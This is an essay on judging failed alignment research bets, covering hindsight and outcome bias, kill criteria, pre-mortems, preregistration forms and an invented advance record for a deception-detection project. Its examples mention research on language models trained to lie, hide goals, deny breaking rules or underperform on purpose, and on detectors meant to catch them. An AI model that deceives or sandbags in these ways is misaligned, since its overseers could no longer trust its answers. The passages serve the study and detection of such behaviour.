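# Written Kill Criteria and Pre-Registered Expectations in Alignment Research

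## Why a failed research bet is hard to judge afterwards

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they do not. Many projects fail, including well-chosen ones, because researchers cannot yet try their methods on the more capable systems the methods are meant for, and ideas that look good on paper often do badly in the first experiments. Even specialists struggle to tell which ideas will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which 25 researchers judged 45 pairs of published ideas and predicted which idea in each pair had performed better in experiments. Alignment was one of five topics. Majority votes of five specialists were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. The sample was small and deliberately hard, but even the best forecaster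 on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, reached only 60% overall.

A research bet is a decision to spend time or money on research whose result is uncertain. When a bet fails, a funder, a manager or the researchers have to decide whether the group chose well and lost, or chose badly and found a justification later. To help tell the difference, some groups write down before the work starts what would count as success, what they expect to find and what would make them stop (the kill criterion). The argument for doing this starts from how people judge decisions once they know the result.

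### Good decisions and good results

A decision can be judged ex ante, by what the people making it knew or could reasonably have known at the time, or ex post, with knowledge of how things turned out. Decision analysts hold that only the ex ante judgment is about the quality of the decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, "A decision is therefore a bet", by which he meant that whether a decision was good depends on the stakes and the odds.

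| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | The odds justified the cost, and the project worked | The odds justified the cost, and the project failed anyway |
| **Unsound decision** | The odds did not justify the cost, and the team got lucky | The odds did not justify the cost, and the project failed |

A project's result shows whether the bet succeeded, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the bet was sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sound bets succeed 30% of the time and unsound ones 10%. If a judge initially gives a bet a 50% chance of being sound, a failure should lower that to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or about 44%, and a success should raise it to 75%. When most projects fail regardless of who picks them, one failure is little evidence of poor judgment. Five independent failures by a team whose bets are all sound or all unsound would lower the probability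 to 22%, but few teams make that many comparable bets, and a judge usually has only one project to look at. Even a one-in-twenty chance can be worth taking if the prize is large enough, so poor odds alone don't make a bet unsound.

### Hindsight bias

The 44% in that example is based on the assumption that the judge can still see the odds as they were before the result. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable a result was once one knows it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that began research on this bias.

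Students read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true, so three of the four received a false ending. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read a given ending rated it as more probable than students who had read none. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the largest was for a British victory, from 33.8% to 57.2%. The endings also changed which facts students thought mattered. Those who believed that the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from early defeats.

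Asking people to ignore the ending did little to reduce its effect. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, but knowing still raised their answers by 9.2 points. In a third, students had to guess the answers of other students who had not seen the ending, and they overstated those answers by 8.7 points. A funder's position is similar to that of the students in the third experiment, because the funder also knows the result and has to reconstruct what somebody else could have seen.

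These famous experiments have a mixed replication record. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, d = 0.60. (d is the gap between two group averages, measured in standard deviations; 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.) Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, preregistered a repeat of the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no difference, with a pooled estimate of d = 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one more failed replication.

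The wider literature supports a real but modest hindsight bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found an average effect of d = 0.39 across 95 studies. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which it called small. That converts to a d of about 0.35, so the two reviews nearly agree. A shift of this size could easily change the verdict on a borderline bet, but it would not make an obviously good bet look obviously bad.

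### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is rating a decision as better or worse because of its result, with the information available at the time held fixed. It differs from hindsight bias, which distorts the judge's view of how likely the result was. Outcome bias distorts the verdict even when the judge is given the correct probabilities. A judge can have both biases at once.

Baron and Hershey gave 20 undergraduates 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician recommends a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The decision and the information available were the same in both versions of the case, but the average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the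 matched pairs, the gap was 0.70 points. Seven of the eight students who were asked whether outcomes should count said they should not, but their ratings still favored decisions that turned out well.

A patient's death might be fair evidence of a mistake, because a real physician always knows more than a short description can hold. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with money and a fair roulette wheel, in which participants knew everything relevant to the decision. A man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, participants rated his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

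Outcome bias has replicated better than Fischhoff's design. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered repeat of the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, an effect of d = 1.10. When the patient made the choice, the effect was d = 0.77. These results come from a single medical story, so the exact effect sizes may not carry over to research.

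In the same study, only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and they too showed the bias (d = 0.64). Most of the others thought that it should count. If a research team asks its funder to judge the decision and ignore the result, the funder may reject that principle.

### The defence that "it was reasonable at the time"

When someone judges a research bet by its result, the usual reply is that the choice was reasonable at the time. That reply is correct and complete if the odds and the stakes did favour the project and no easy check would have changed them. Fischhoff called it "unfair and self-defeating" to punish people for surprises that are inevitable when information is limited. Punishing every failure would also lead researchers to pick projects that cannot fail.

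A recent case from alignment research, involving two tools for interpretability, shows how hard it is to tell whether the defence holds. Interpretability is the attempt to understand what a neural network is doing internally. A network's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite that list as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They hope each feature will match one concept a person can recognise.

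A linear probe is much simpler. Researchers collect examples with and without one property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups. The probe detects only that property.

Researchers put a great deal of effort into sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. They compared them with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with tricks absent from the training examples. The linear probes were nearly perfect. A probe built on one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data, and one built on about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on the new ones. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025),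 in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found no consistent gain over simple methods. The DeepMind team cut back its basic work on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, later told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

In favour of the original investment, the team explained that autoencoders had seemed able to transform the rest of interpretability, and that they did find far more structure than chance would produce. But linear probes were already years old and took little compute to run, so somebody could have made the comparison sooner. That objection is fair, because ex ante judgment covers what people could reasonably have known. However, the critic who raises it already knows which comparison turned out to matter, much as Fischhoff's students knew which detail about the British officers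 to emphasise.

Early signs of progress are also hard to judge afterwards. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that common quality scores for autoencoders are often about the same on a trained network as on one with random weights. High scores were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed. Whether a careful team would have checked this in 2023 is now a matter of opinion.

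Even the apparent result of a bet can change as new evidence comes in. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that autoencoders can beat simple methods at steering, which means altering a model's internal activity to change its output, but *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found no clear gain from them in detecting deception, apart from one partial exception. A bet that looked lost in 2025 could still look better later, though the quality of the original decision would be the same.

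A more basic weakness of the defence is that a team can offer it whether it chose well or badly. A statement should change a judge's estimate only if people who chose well make it more often than people who chose badly. When no document shows what a team thought, both kinds of team will say that the choice was reasonable, so the judge in the earlier example should stay at 44%.

Adding that everyone in the field agreed does not help much. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen experienced practitioners predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares two versions of a product on real users. They were right 48.5% of the time, yet they agreed so closely that they were statistically equivalent to fewer than two independent opinions. AI researchers may share fewer errors. The specialists recruited by Wen and colleagues sided with their own majority 75.1% of the time,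 not far above the roughly 69% expected if groups of five had tossed coins. Still, agreement mostly shows that a team's view was not unusual, and is weak evidence that the odds were good.

Some researchers doubt that people can always give good reasons for a good bet. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post in which the DeepMind team explained its turn towards more practical work, argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will matter. If so, some excellent bets would have had weak written justifications, and their defenders would be telling the truth but have no evidence to support it.

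Judging a research bet by its result is not a bias when there is no evidence of the original reasoning. Baron and Hershey note that an outcome is legitimate evidence when the decision-maker knew things the judge does not, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. A team that kept no record of its reasoning therefore has little ground to object when its funder considers the result.

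### Honest people misremember too

Asking the researchers what they had expected does not solve the problem, even if they answer honestly. In early 1972, before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the probabilities of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. The failed replications described above tested imagined judgments, not remembered ones, so they do not bear on this finding.

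Hindsight bias may occur even when a person never learns the outcome they tried to predict. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an earlier experiment by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, in which people's memories of their estimates also shifted when they learned the true values of other items in the same domain. If that carries over to research, a few years of reading other groups' papers could change what a scientist remembers believing.

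The Nixon result implies that researchers whose project failed will remember having been less hopeful than they were. They may sincerely say "We always knew it was a long shot" and be wrong. An outside critic, subject to the same bias, will feel that the failure was easy to foresee. The researchers will treat this apparent predictability as an excuse and the critic will treat it as grounds for blame, but neither has anything to check their impression against.

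*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their past perspective might reduce it. A dated document written before the work began would preserve some of that perspective. This leaves open whether the document would let a later judge tell a sound bet that failed from an excuse made up afterwards.

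## What a written record contains

A document written before the work starts helps a later judge only if the judge can compare it with what happened. Three kinds of statement make that possible:

- A success condition is an observable result, stated in advance, that would count as the project having worked.
- A predicted result is what the researchers expect to observe, stated in advance, ideally with a probability.
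- An abandonment threshold, or kill criterion, is a result and a date, stated in advance, at which the project is to stop.

An advance record is a dated document, written before the work, that contains at least one of these statements and the reasons for it. If a team later changes its record, it adds an amendment, a dated note that states the change and the reason.

### Success, prediction and stopping

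Each statement can exist without the others. The sponsor of a prize for the first detector to reach a certain score sets a success condition, but need not predict that anyone will win or tell entrants when to give up. The people who estimated the chance of a meeting between Nixon and Mao gave predicted results, but they had no project to complete or abandon. A team exploring a model's internal activity with no definite goal could still set an abandonment threshold, such as agreeing to stop on 30 June unless another group has started using something the team found.

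People who confuse a project's success condition with its predicted result will think a team broke a promise when a project it openly called unlikely to succeed fails. A team that gives its project a 30% chance of success is predicting that it will probably fail, and may still be right to try. X, a technology lab owned by Google's parent company, plans on this basis. In *The Moonshot Factory Operating Manual*, the lab's head, Astro Teller (2016), describes a year-long stage in which small teams work on the riskiest parts of an idea. He writes that X generally expected to kill half of the projects at that stage.

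A team that misses its success condition need not stop. If it wanted a 10-point improvement by its deadline and got 8, a funder might sensibly pay for three more months. A team may also stop after succeeding, as X's Foghorn team did. It made carbon-neutral fuel from seawater, then shelved the project because it saw no way to compete with the price of gasoline.

The final success condition is a poor threshold for abandoning a project because the team can check whether that condition has been met only after the money is spent.

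### States and dates

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, popularised a standard form for kill criteria. Drake's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit* gives it as "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit". Coaching for Leaders' *How to Quit Bad Stuff Faster, with Annie Duke* shortens this to "a state and a date".

Some limits work without a date. Duke's example is a poker player who leaves the table after losing $2,000, and the player knows at once when that has happened. Research projects rarely fail so visibly. Usually the result the team hoped for just hasn't arrived, and another month might always bring it. A date sets the point at which the team counts the missing result as a failure.

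A record that gives a date but not the state that would end the project, such as "review progress in June", commits the team only to holding a meeting. Wharton Executive Education's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals*, a short guide drawn from Duke's book *Quit*, recommends regular reviews of costs and benefits but treats kill criteria as a separate step. One example it gives is to keep developing a product unless it misses specified benchmarks within two months. A kill criterion makes the team decide what counts as bad news beforehand, rather than at a review after months of work, although they still have to work out where the threshold should lie. Duke also suggests asking a mentor, or "quitting coach", to hold the team to the criterion.

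X uses the same device and calls it "kill signals". A team agrees on measurements at the start and should walk away if it reaches them or, in many cases, fails to reach them in time. Teller says that Foghorn hit its kill signals, but his two accounts describe the test differently. In the operating manual, the team could see no way to a competitive price within five to ten years. In the later account, *Tackle the Monkey First* (Teller, 2016), X would stop investing unless the team could prove that a competitive price was possible within five years. Both may be fair summaries, but neither quotes the original wording, so an outsider cannot check whether the team stopped where it had agreed to.

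### The hardest part first

A kill criterion that names a state and a date doesn't help if the state is too easy to reach. Teller advises attempting the hardest part of a project first. He imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. Some people will build the pedestal first so that they have something to show when the boss soon asks for an update, but the pedestal is worthless if the monkey can't learn.

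In an interview with Deloitte, Duke gave two more reasons to leave the pedestal until later: the team learns nothing by building what it already knew it could build, and the effort spent makes quitting harder if the monkey turns out to be untrainable. According to the notes from Coaching for Leaders, people who are stuck on the monkey also tend to go back to building pedestals instead of giving up.

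Progress on the easy parts of a project is a poor threshold for deciding whether to abandon it, even though it gives the team something good to report to its funder. If 95% of teams would pass a check whether or not their idea works, a project with a 30% chance of success before the check still has a 30% chance after passing it.

In deception research, telling a model to lie and training a detector on its answers is much easier than catching a model that learned to lie during training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors on both kinds of lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that did not read the model's written reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on models told to lie and 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. A team whose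 threshold covered only the first kind of lie would have continued with a detector that might be close to guessing on the second.

A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) made progress on the hard part. In *Telling FIBS*, they trained larger detectors on far more varied examples and found them highly effective in a hidden-goal setting that Cooney and colleagues had used. A team can learn whether the hard part of a project is feasible only by trying it, which is why Teller recommends trying it early.

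### Milestones and pre-mortems

A milestone is a point that a team plans to reach. It becomes an abandonment threshold only if the team also commits to stopping when it misses the milestone by a certain date. At X, teams turn their biggest risks into milestones, and a team that reaches one can get more money or staff. The Loon project, which aimed to provide internet access from balloons, had an early milestone of keeping balloons up for three months. After reaching it, the team worked on cutting the balloons' cost. Teller does not say what would have happened if the team had missed the milestone.

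A pre-mortem is an exercise for finding risks. The leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone writes down reasons why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a session in which a team member who had been silent at a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention.

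The evidence for pre-mortems is limited but favourable. Klein overstates research from 1989 in citing it as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, participants produced about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. Collins also describes a 2016 experiment with 101 program managers and engineers, in which teams using pre-mortems found more risks that expert judges rated both creative and plausible than teams using ordinary brainstorming did.

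A pre-mortem produces a list of worries and some changes to the plan. To turn a worry such as "the detector only works on familiar lies" into a threshold, the team still has to choose a test, a score and a date.

### What preregistration forms leave out

Preregistration means depositing hypotheses, methods and planned analyses in a dated archive before running a study. The analysis plan fixes how the researchers will get from data to a conclusion, so they cannot try many analyses and report the most flattering one.

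The temptation to choose which result to report after seeing them all is strong in experiments on AI models, which are cheap to repeat. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for estimates to shift towards a number seen earlier. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse, so a researcher who chose a combination afterwards could have reported either.

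The default form on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans, shows what researchers usually write down. *OSF Prereg* (Bowman, DeHaven and colleagues, 2016) sets out the form's 25 items, which cover the hypotheses, design, sample, variables, statistical tests and rules for excluding data. Researchers also give the study's background and purpose, but no item covers why they chose it over other projects or how likely the hypothesis is to be true. The form's "stopping rule" governs when to stop recruiting participants, not when to abandon the project.

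The shorter *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org* has the same gaps. Its instruction on sample size is "No need to justify the decision, but be precise". Precision suits the template's purpose, which is to let readers check whether researchers picked their analysis after seeing the data. Readers also need the justification if they want to judge whether the project was a sensible use of six months.

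Forms designed for machine learning come closer. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-stage form. Before training a model, researchers name the measure of success, the test data and the baselines (simpler methods used for comparison). Before testing it, they describe the finished model, report any changes of plan and state whether they have already looked at the test data. Vaccaro's template adds the exact model version and prompts, the history of pilot tests and a rule for interpreting the result, such as a minimum effect size. It also allows a study to proceed in stages if the researchers fix the rules for moving between them beforehand. In Vaccaro's example, such a rule makes the task easier or harder after a pilot. A team could also write a rule that ends the project, but the template doesn't prompt them to.

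A registered report adds an outside opinion. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) explains that a journal reviews the plan before the researchers do the work, and promises to publish the study whatever it finds if they follow the plan. The reviewers have to decide whether the question is worth asking without knowing the answer, so their acceptance is evidence that the question seemed worthwhile in advance. But they don't compare the study with what else the team could have done with the same money.

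DARPA, the US military's research agency, assesses proposals with eight questions known as the *Heilmeier Catechism*. Applicants explain how people solve the problem today, what is new in their approach and why they think it will succeed, along with the risks, cost and duration. They also describe "the mid-term and final 'exams'" that will check for success. These questions cover most of what preregistration forms leave out, but applicants don't have to give a probability of success or say what happens if the project fails its mid-term exam. A complete advance record would include both, along with answers to a funder's questions written as precisely as a preregistration form requires, and would set the threshold for stopping the project.

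### A full record for an invented project

The project, team and numbers below are invented. The team wants to build a tool that detects deceptive answers from a model's internal activity. The tool has to beat a linear probe, the simple classifier that did well in Google DeepMind's comparison.

| Item | Entry in the invented record |
|---|---|
| Date | Written 15 December 2025. Work runs from 1 January to 30 June 2026. |
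| Project | A detector that combines activity from many stages of a model's processing. The linear probe reads one stage. |
| Meaning of "deceptive" | A false statement that conflicts with what the model shows it knows: earlier in the conversation, in its written reasoning, or when it answers the same question with no encouragement to lie. |
| Training data | Lies told in role-play and lies told on instruction. |
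| Held-out data | March test: models trained to hide a fact about the user. June test: models trained to hide a goal, and models that deny breaking a rule. Each kind has 2,000 deceptive answers and 2,000 honest ones. |
| Baseline | A linear probe trained on the same examples. The team froze its code on 15 December. |
| Success condition | On the June test, the detector catches at least 10 percentage points more deceptive answers than the probe, when each wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. |
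| Predicted result | 30% chance of meeting the success condition. 50% chance of passing the March test. |
| Reason for the odds | The team has tried ten times before to improve on a simple baseline, and reached its target three times. |
| Abandonment threshold | If the detector's lead over the probe on 31 March is under 4 points, measured in the same way, the team stops and publishes what it has. |
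| Assumptions | The models know that their false answers are false. Models trained to lie in a laboratory resemble models that learn to lie by accident. |
| Alternatives rejected | A second language model that reads the transcript: costly to run, and blind when a lie and an honest answer have the same wording. Sparse autoencoder features: no consistent gain in earlier tests. Better training data for the linear probe: cheap and promising, but another group is already doing it. |
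| Cost | Two researchers for six months and $60,000 of computing. Stopping in March saves about half. |
| Judge | A named researcher from another group, who keeps the March and June data, runs each test once and announces the result. |
| Amendments | The team sends any change, with its date and reason, to the judge before the next test. |

If the team obeys its threshold, the project can succeed only if it passes the March test. The team gives it a 50% chance of passing and a 30% chance of success overall, which implies a 60% chance of success once it passes (0.30 / 0.50). If the team thinks 60% is too high, it should change one of the other figures before it starts. The 4-point threshold also has to be larger than the noise. With 2,000 deceptive answers, random variation in the choice of examples could move the measured lead by roughly 3 points either way, so with a threshold of 1 or 2 points,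 the result would have depended partly on chance.

Freezing the baseline's code matters because a mistake in it can decide the outcome. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set a well-known linear probe's threshold for flagging an answer. The original researchers had reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. After the correction, it caught 73.2%. A new detector could then beat the probe by 10 points, which was impossible at 96%.

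The choice of test data matters for the same reason. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the same probe scored above 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, on some common datasets, including one about insider trading. A team that tested on those datasets would have almost no room to show an improvement.

Listing the assumptions helps a judge work out why a project failed. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Some may only have learned to repeat a false answer. If the invented team used such models and its detector found nothing, the labels might be at fault. The judge could see from the list that the team had knowingly relied on the labels, and could ask why the team didn't check them first.

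The rejected alternatives show what else the team could have done with the money. Its objection to a monitor that reads only text is reasonable, because Hollinsworth and colleagues built two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, and only one of them was lying. Its reason for leaving the probe's training data to another group is weaker. A critic could use the team's own record, written before anyone knew the result, to argue that working on the training data was the better project.

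### The same record, written vaguely

The same invented team might instead have written this:

> The team will develop richer detectors of deception in AI models and is cautiously optimistic that they will meaningfully outperform existing methods on held-out data in the first half of 2026. It will review progress in the spring and change course if the results are disappointing.

Many readers would find this perfectly acceptable in a grant proposal, but a judge could check very little of it in July.

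| Vague wording | What nobody can check afterwards |
|---|---|
| "richer detectors" | Whether the detector in the final paper is the one the team set out to build or the ninth one it tried |
| "deception" | Which answers should count, and whether the team thought about what the models knew |
| "cautiously optimistic" | Whether the team put its chances at 30% or 80% |
| "meaningfully outperform" | How large a gain was enough, and how many false alarms were acceptable |
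| "existing methods" | Whether the rival was a well-built linear probe or something easier to beat |
| "held-out data" | Whether the test used new kinds of lie or just new examples of familiar ones |
| "review progress in the spring" | On what date, and whether any result would have ended the project |
| No mention of assumptions, alternatives, cost or a judge | Whether the bet looked better than other uses of the money, and who decides if it paid off |

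Even the technical phrase "held-out data" can describe tests of very different difficulty. Researchers often set aside a random share of the examples they already have, which tests a detector only on lies like those it was trained on. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) instead trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on three datasets about insider trading and deliberate underperformance, which is a far harder test to pass.

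Suppose the detector leads the probe by 5 points in March and by 6 in June. Under the full record, the team was right to continue in March but failed in June, which it had said was more likely than success. Under the vague record, the team can call 6 points a meaningful gain and a critic can call it disappointing, and both views are consistent with what the team wrote.

Many teams are vague without noticing, though some do it on purpose. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students in machine learning fill in the researchers' form for a practice problem. A few listed options they might try instead of an exact plan, and several had to be reminded to commit to their choices before training.

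## What a record can and cannot show about the original reasoning

Suppose the invented team's detector leads the linear probe by only 6 points in June, short of its target of 10. The team investigates and finds that many of the test models did not know their false answers were false, so the detector had little deception to find. The team tells its funder that it had always seen this as a risk. The funder checks the December record, which lists the assumption that the models know their false answers are false.

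The funder can then argue as follows:

1. The dated record fixes what the team claimed before the result.
2. An excuse that somebody makes up after the result cannot have influenced a document written before it.
3. So where the team's later defence matches the record, the team did not make that defence up afterwards.

A written record is useful because it keeps its original wording, while people can misremember what they thought. People who tried to recall their forecasts of President Nixon's trips, for example, misremembered them. This argument for written records depends on some conditions, though, and it does not show that the original research bet was sound.

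### What the dates establish

The record has to predate the result, not just the published paper. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, a survey of the philosophy of prediction, imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts that same evidence. In a similar example from *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023), Hippocrates examines some wounded soldiers with two hypotheses in mind, sees that one hypothesis is doing badly, and registers only the other, which is therefore a "post-diction".

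Some people do this on purpose, but AI researchers could easily do it by accident. An experiment may take only an afternoon, and few papers on language processing introduce new datasets, as Søgaard and colleagues point out. A team has therefore often seen its test data before it writes a plan. The invented team avoided this by having an outside researcher keep the data.

The defence also has to match something specific in the record. "The results may not generalise" matches almost any failure of any detector. A team may also have mentioned a risk once, near the end of a list of fifteen, and later describe it as its main worry. The record then shows that the team had thought of the risk, but not that it was the team's main worry.

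Even when a team's later defence of a project matches its written record exactly, the match does not show that the bet was sound. The team could have chosen the project for a bad reason, recorded that reason in December, and repeated it accurately in July. Another team might choose a project on a whim and invent its reasons after the failure, yet still have made a good bet, because the odds in December justified the resources the project needed. Whether a bet was sound and whether the team made up its reasons afterwards are therefore separate questions.

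### How much a match should change a judge's mind

A match, like any other defence, is evidence of soundness only to the extent that sound teams produce it more often than unsound ones. In an invented example, a judge starts by giving a failed project a 50% chance of having been a sound bet.

| What the judge learns | How often with sound teams | How often with unsound teams | Chance the bet was sound |
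|---|---|---|---|
| The team says "it was reasonable at the time" | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| The record names the actual cause of failure | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| The record does not name the actual cause | 40% | 80% | 33% |

The 75% comes from Bayes' rule. Out of 200 failed projects, 100 sound bets and 100 unsound ones, 60 of the sound bets and 20 of the unsound ones have records that name the cause. Sound bets therefore account for 60 of the 80 such records, or 75%. The spoken defence is equally common in both groups, so it leaves the judge at 50%.

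In the earlier example, the failure had already lowered the judge's estimate from 50% to 44%. If the 60% and 20% figures apply to failed projects, finding the cause in the record would raise that estimate to 70%.

Naming the cause can count in a team's favour only if not naming it counts against the team. Eighty of the 200 records name the cause and 120 do not, so the weighted average of 75% and 33% is 50% again. A team therefore takes a risk by writing a record, since the record may make it look worse.

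The result depends on the ratio between the share of sound teams that named the cause (60%) and the share of unsound teams that did (20%). If 50% of unsound teams had named it, finding it in the record would raise the judge's probability that the team was sound from 50% to only 55%. A team can push the ratio towards 1 by listing every risk it can think of. If such lists included the cause for 95% of sound teams and 90% of unsound ones, finding it would raise the probability by about one percentage point.

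The judge can also weaken the evidence by reading generously. Someone who knows the labels were at fault can easily read a sentence about "data quality" as a warning about labels. A funder can guard against this by having someone note which risks each record names, and how specifically, before they learn what went wrong.

Naming the cause can even count against a team that skipped an easy check. The invented team might have been able to test its assumption in a week by asking the models the same questions without encouraging them to lie. Suppose that 60 sound teams and 20 unsound teams named the cause. Of the sound teams, 50 explained why they had no easy way to check it and 10 skipped an easy check. Of the unsound teams, 5 gave such an explanation and 15 skipped an easy check. The judge's estimate that the team was sound should then rise to 91% after reading a good explanation, and fall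 to 40% after finding that the team had skipped an easy check.

### When there is no record

By the same arithmetic, a missing record is usually weak evidence of bad reasoning. When few teams keep records, most teams with sound reasoning have none. Suppose 10% of sound teams and 5% of unsound ones keep records. A judge who is 50% confident that a team's reasoning was sound should drop to about 49% on learning that it kept no record.

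A missing record would be stronger evidence against a team if keeping records became normal. If 90% of sound teams and 60% of unsound ones kept them, a missing record would lower the judge's estimate that a team is sound from 50% to 20%. So a funder that has never asked for records has little reason to hold their absence against a team, while one that requires them can reasonably ask why a team has none. A team without a record may also have dated emails, meeting notes or code that show some of its thinking, although the team will choose which of them to share.

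### Written reasons and actual reasons

A record shows what a team wrote, which may differ from what it believed. A team asking for money has a reason to write that the chance of success is 30% when it thinks 10%, while a team worried about being blamed has a reason to understate it. In *Preregistration and Predictivism*, a paper on the philosophical case for preregistration, Choi accepts that preregistration documents "do not literally record the thoughts of researchers" but holds that they are informative about researchers' decisions and the reasons for them.

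How much the gap matters depends on what the judge wants to know. A funder deciding whether the project was worth paying for can assess the written reasons on their merits, regardless of who believed them. A good argument for the detector is still good if a researcher copied it from a colleague. A stated probability is harder to assess without knowing whether anyone believed it, because much of its value comes from being the honest opinion of somebody who knows the work. One project's result will rarely show that a stated 30% wasn't the team's honest estimate, though a judge who scores many such forecasts may notice that a team's numbers are always too high.

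A sincere belief can also be badly founded. If the baselines in the invented team's ten earlier attempts were all much weaker than the linear probe, the team's 30% estimate was too high. The record lets a critic find the mistake, but it doesn't make the original reasoning any better.

The hardest cases are those in which researchers use good judgment but have no reasoning to write down. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, describes a study of medical researchers running a preregistered trial in the Netherlands. They made some decisions without considering any alternative, so they could not have registered these as choices. In a paper written partly as a dialogue, Søgaard and colleagues have one speaker argue that many projects start from "a simple gut feeling". His example is a study of a language model trained on many languages, which found that what the model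 learned in one language carried over to others, most easily between languages with similar grammar. He doubts that the researchers could have foreseen even which differences between languages would be interesting. The other speaker replies that they could have specified the range of things they would examine, or simply called the work exploratory.

Researchers who cannot explain a hunch can still write down how likely they think it is to work. Choi retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher that shows why this would be useful. Someone tosses a coin 99 times, and the results look random. Adel watches and reports all 99. Peter sees none of them but has predicted every one in advance. Both then predict that the next toss will be heads. They have made the same 100 claims about the coin, yet Maher thinks we should give Adel's forecast a 50% chance and be nearly certain of Peter's.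 Peter must have a reliable method, and we can know this without knowing what the method is.

Suppose a judge initially gives Peter a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a perfect method, and assumes he is otherwise guessing. The judge should raise that chance to 0.2% after one correct call, about 51% after ten, and 99.9% after twenty. A researcher with good but unexplained judgment could earn trust in the same way, but research projects take months and nobody judges them perfectly, so gathering enough evidence could take a whole career. A probability given without reasons is worth very little for a single failed project.

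A track record is also misleading if someone has chosen which parts to show. In Choi's example, a researcher reports only 20 of 35 irregular coin tosses, and those 20 alternate perfectly between heads and tails. A group that shows a funder its three best records may have done the same thing, so the funder should ask for all of them.

### Does it matter that a prediction came first?

Maher's example comes from a long dispute among philosophers of science over whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls the view that it does "predictivism". Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, defines accommodation and prediction as most philosophers now use the terms. A hypothesis accommodates data it was designed to fit, and predicts data it fits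 without having been designed to.

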